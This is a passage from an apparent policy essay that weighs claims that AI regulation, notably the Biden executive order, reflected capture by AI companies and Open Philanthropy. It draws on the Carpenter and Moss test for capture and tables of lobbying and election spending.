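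The exemption for small companies would also have narrowed over time. If the price of compute halves every two years, a training run that costs $140 million today will cost about $17 million in six years. Far more companies could then afford training runs above the threshold, unless officials raised it as the order required.

The industry's reaction to the order was mixed, whereas one would expect incumbents to welcome rules that favored them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it a "critical step forward". But NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Meta, called it an "AI Red Tape Wishlist" and said it would keep new competitors out. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups, joined other investors and founders in telling Biden that the definition of a dual-use foundation model was too broad and could hurt smaller companies and open-source developers.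 OpenAI and Anthropic had less reason to object, since both had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. A cynic could say that they wanted rivals to have the same obligations, although most of their largest rivals had made the same promises.

The charge that regulation would entrench leading AI companies applies better to licensing than to reporting requirements. Start-ups are less able than large companies to withstand licensing delays. Officials also have more discretion over a licence than over a report, and companies with experienced lobbyists can take advantage of that discretion. Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of nearly all its competitors. OpenAI said that models below a high capability threshold should be exempt, which would have protected small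 developers but not a rival trying to catch up.

Licensing can also hurt incumbents. The export controls of June 2026, which one account compared to a licensing regime, took Anthropic's models off the market.

The Washington Examiner focused on a different policy, the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China, which Buchanan helped design. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Moskovitz could more plausibly have profited from the export limits than from the reporting rules, because the limits deny chips to Anthropic's Chinese competitors and may leave more for American buyers. But some supporters of the limits were mainly concerned about China's military, and Anthropic's support in 2025 is poor evidence of why officials adopted them years earlier.

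### What would count as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued that anyone alleging regulatory capture should be able to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Without evidence of the industry's intent and action, a critic has shown at most that some parties benefited from the policy, which is not enough to establish capture.

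Convincing evidence would include a company's draft that officials copied, messages in which executives discussed using the rules against a competitor, or a record of officials raising a threshold after a firm complained. Payments from a company to the people who wrote the rules would also help. Cruz had none of these. He relied on shared board members, a donor who owned shares, and a claim about who benefited. In his letters to agencies, he inferred from similar material that companies were pursuing an "anti-competitive agenda".

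*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, who mainly worried that companies would use their influence to get weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals over others. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting as the companies' method, followed by advocacy and influence over academics. On this view, the most suspicious thing about the executive order is that it omitted both the independent assessment and the power to hold back unsafe models that Jeff Alstott had recommended. The omission suited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it, and legal doubts could explain it equally well.

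The experts' worry about rules that stress some goals over others fits Open Philanthropy better. A foundation can shift attention towards catastrophic risk without any company paying it to, and companies may benefit if that delays rules on copyright or discrimination. Carpenter and Moss's test would not count this accidental benefit as capture by industry, though the distinction might not matter to people still waiting for those rules.

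### The industry's own political spending

Lazzaro discussed the foundation's activities alongside Big Tech's lobbying in 2023 and treated both as signs of commercial influence. The AI industry's political spending has grown enormously since then.

| Who paid | For what | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Federal lobbying | 2022 | Nearly $69 million |
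| OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal lobbying | 2023 | About $0.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND's work on emerging technology | 2023 | $16 million |
| Good Ventures | Horizon's general support | 2023 | $11.8 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Federal lobbying | January 2024 to September 2026 | About $37 million |
| AI companies, executives and investors | Election spending groups | 2026 midterms | Over $180 million |

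The last figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It covers donations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Andreessen and a few others to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The total is more than six times the foundation's funding for RAND and Horizon in 2023. The donors openly sought to elect candidates who would support their preferred policies. Campaign Legal Center compared their strategy to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign against strict regulation.

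POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO acknowledges that some companies favour more oversight, and Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, part of it to groups that want stricter rules for AI companies.

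The comparison is also less favourable to Open Philanthropy if it is limited to 2023, the year in dispute. RAND and Horizon received $27.8 million, about 50 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying that year. Much of that $27.8 million went on research, training and salaries, however, and older technology giants spent far more on lobbyists than OpenAI and Anthropic did. These figures also exclude Moskovitz's personal political donations, such as the $20 million he pledged in 2016 to help defeat Trump. Still, among organisations concerned mainly with advanced AI, the foundation spent much more in Washington in 2023 than the companies it supposedly served.
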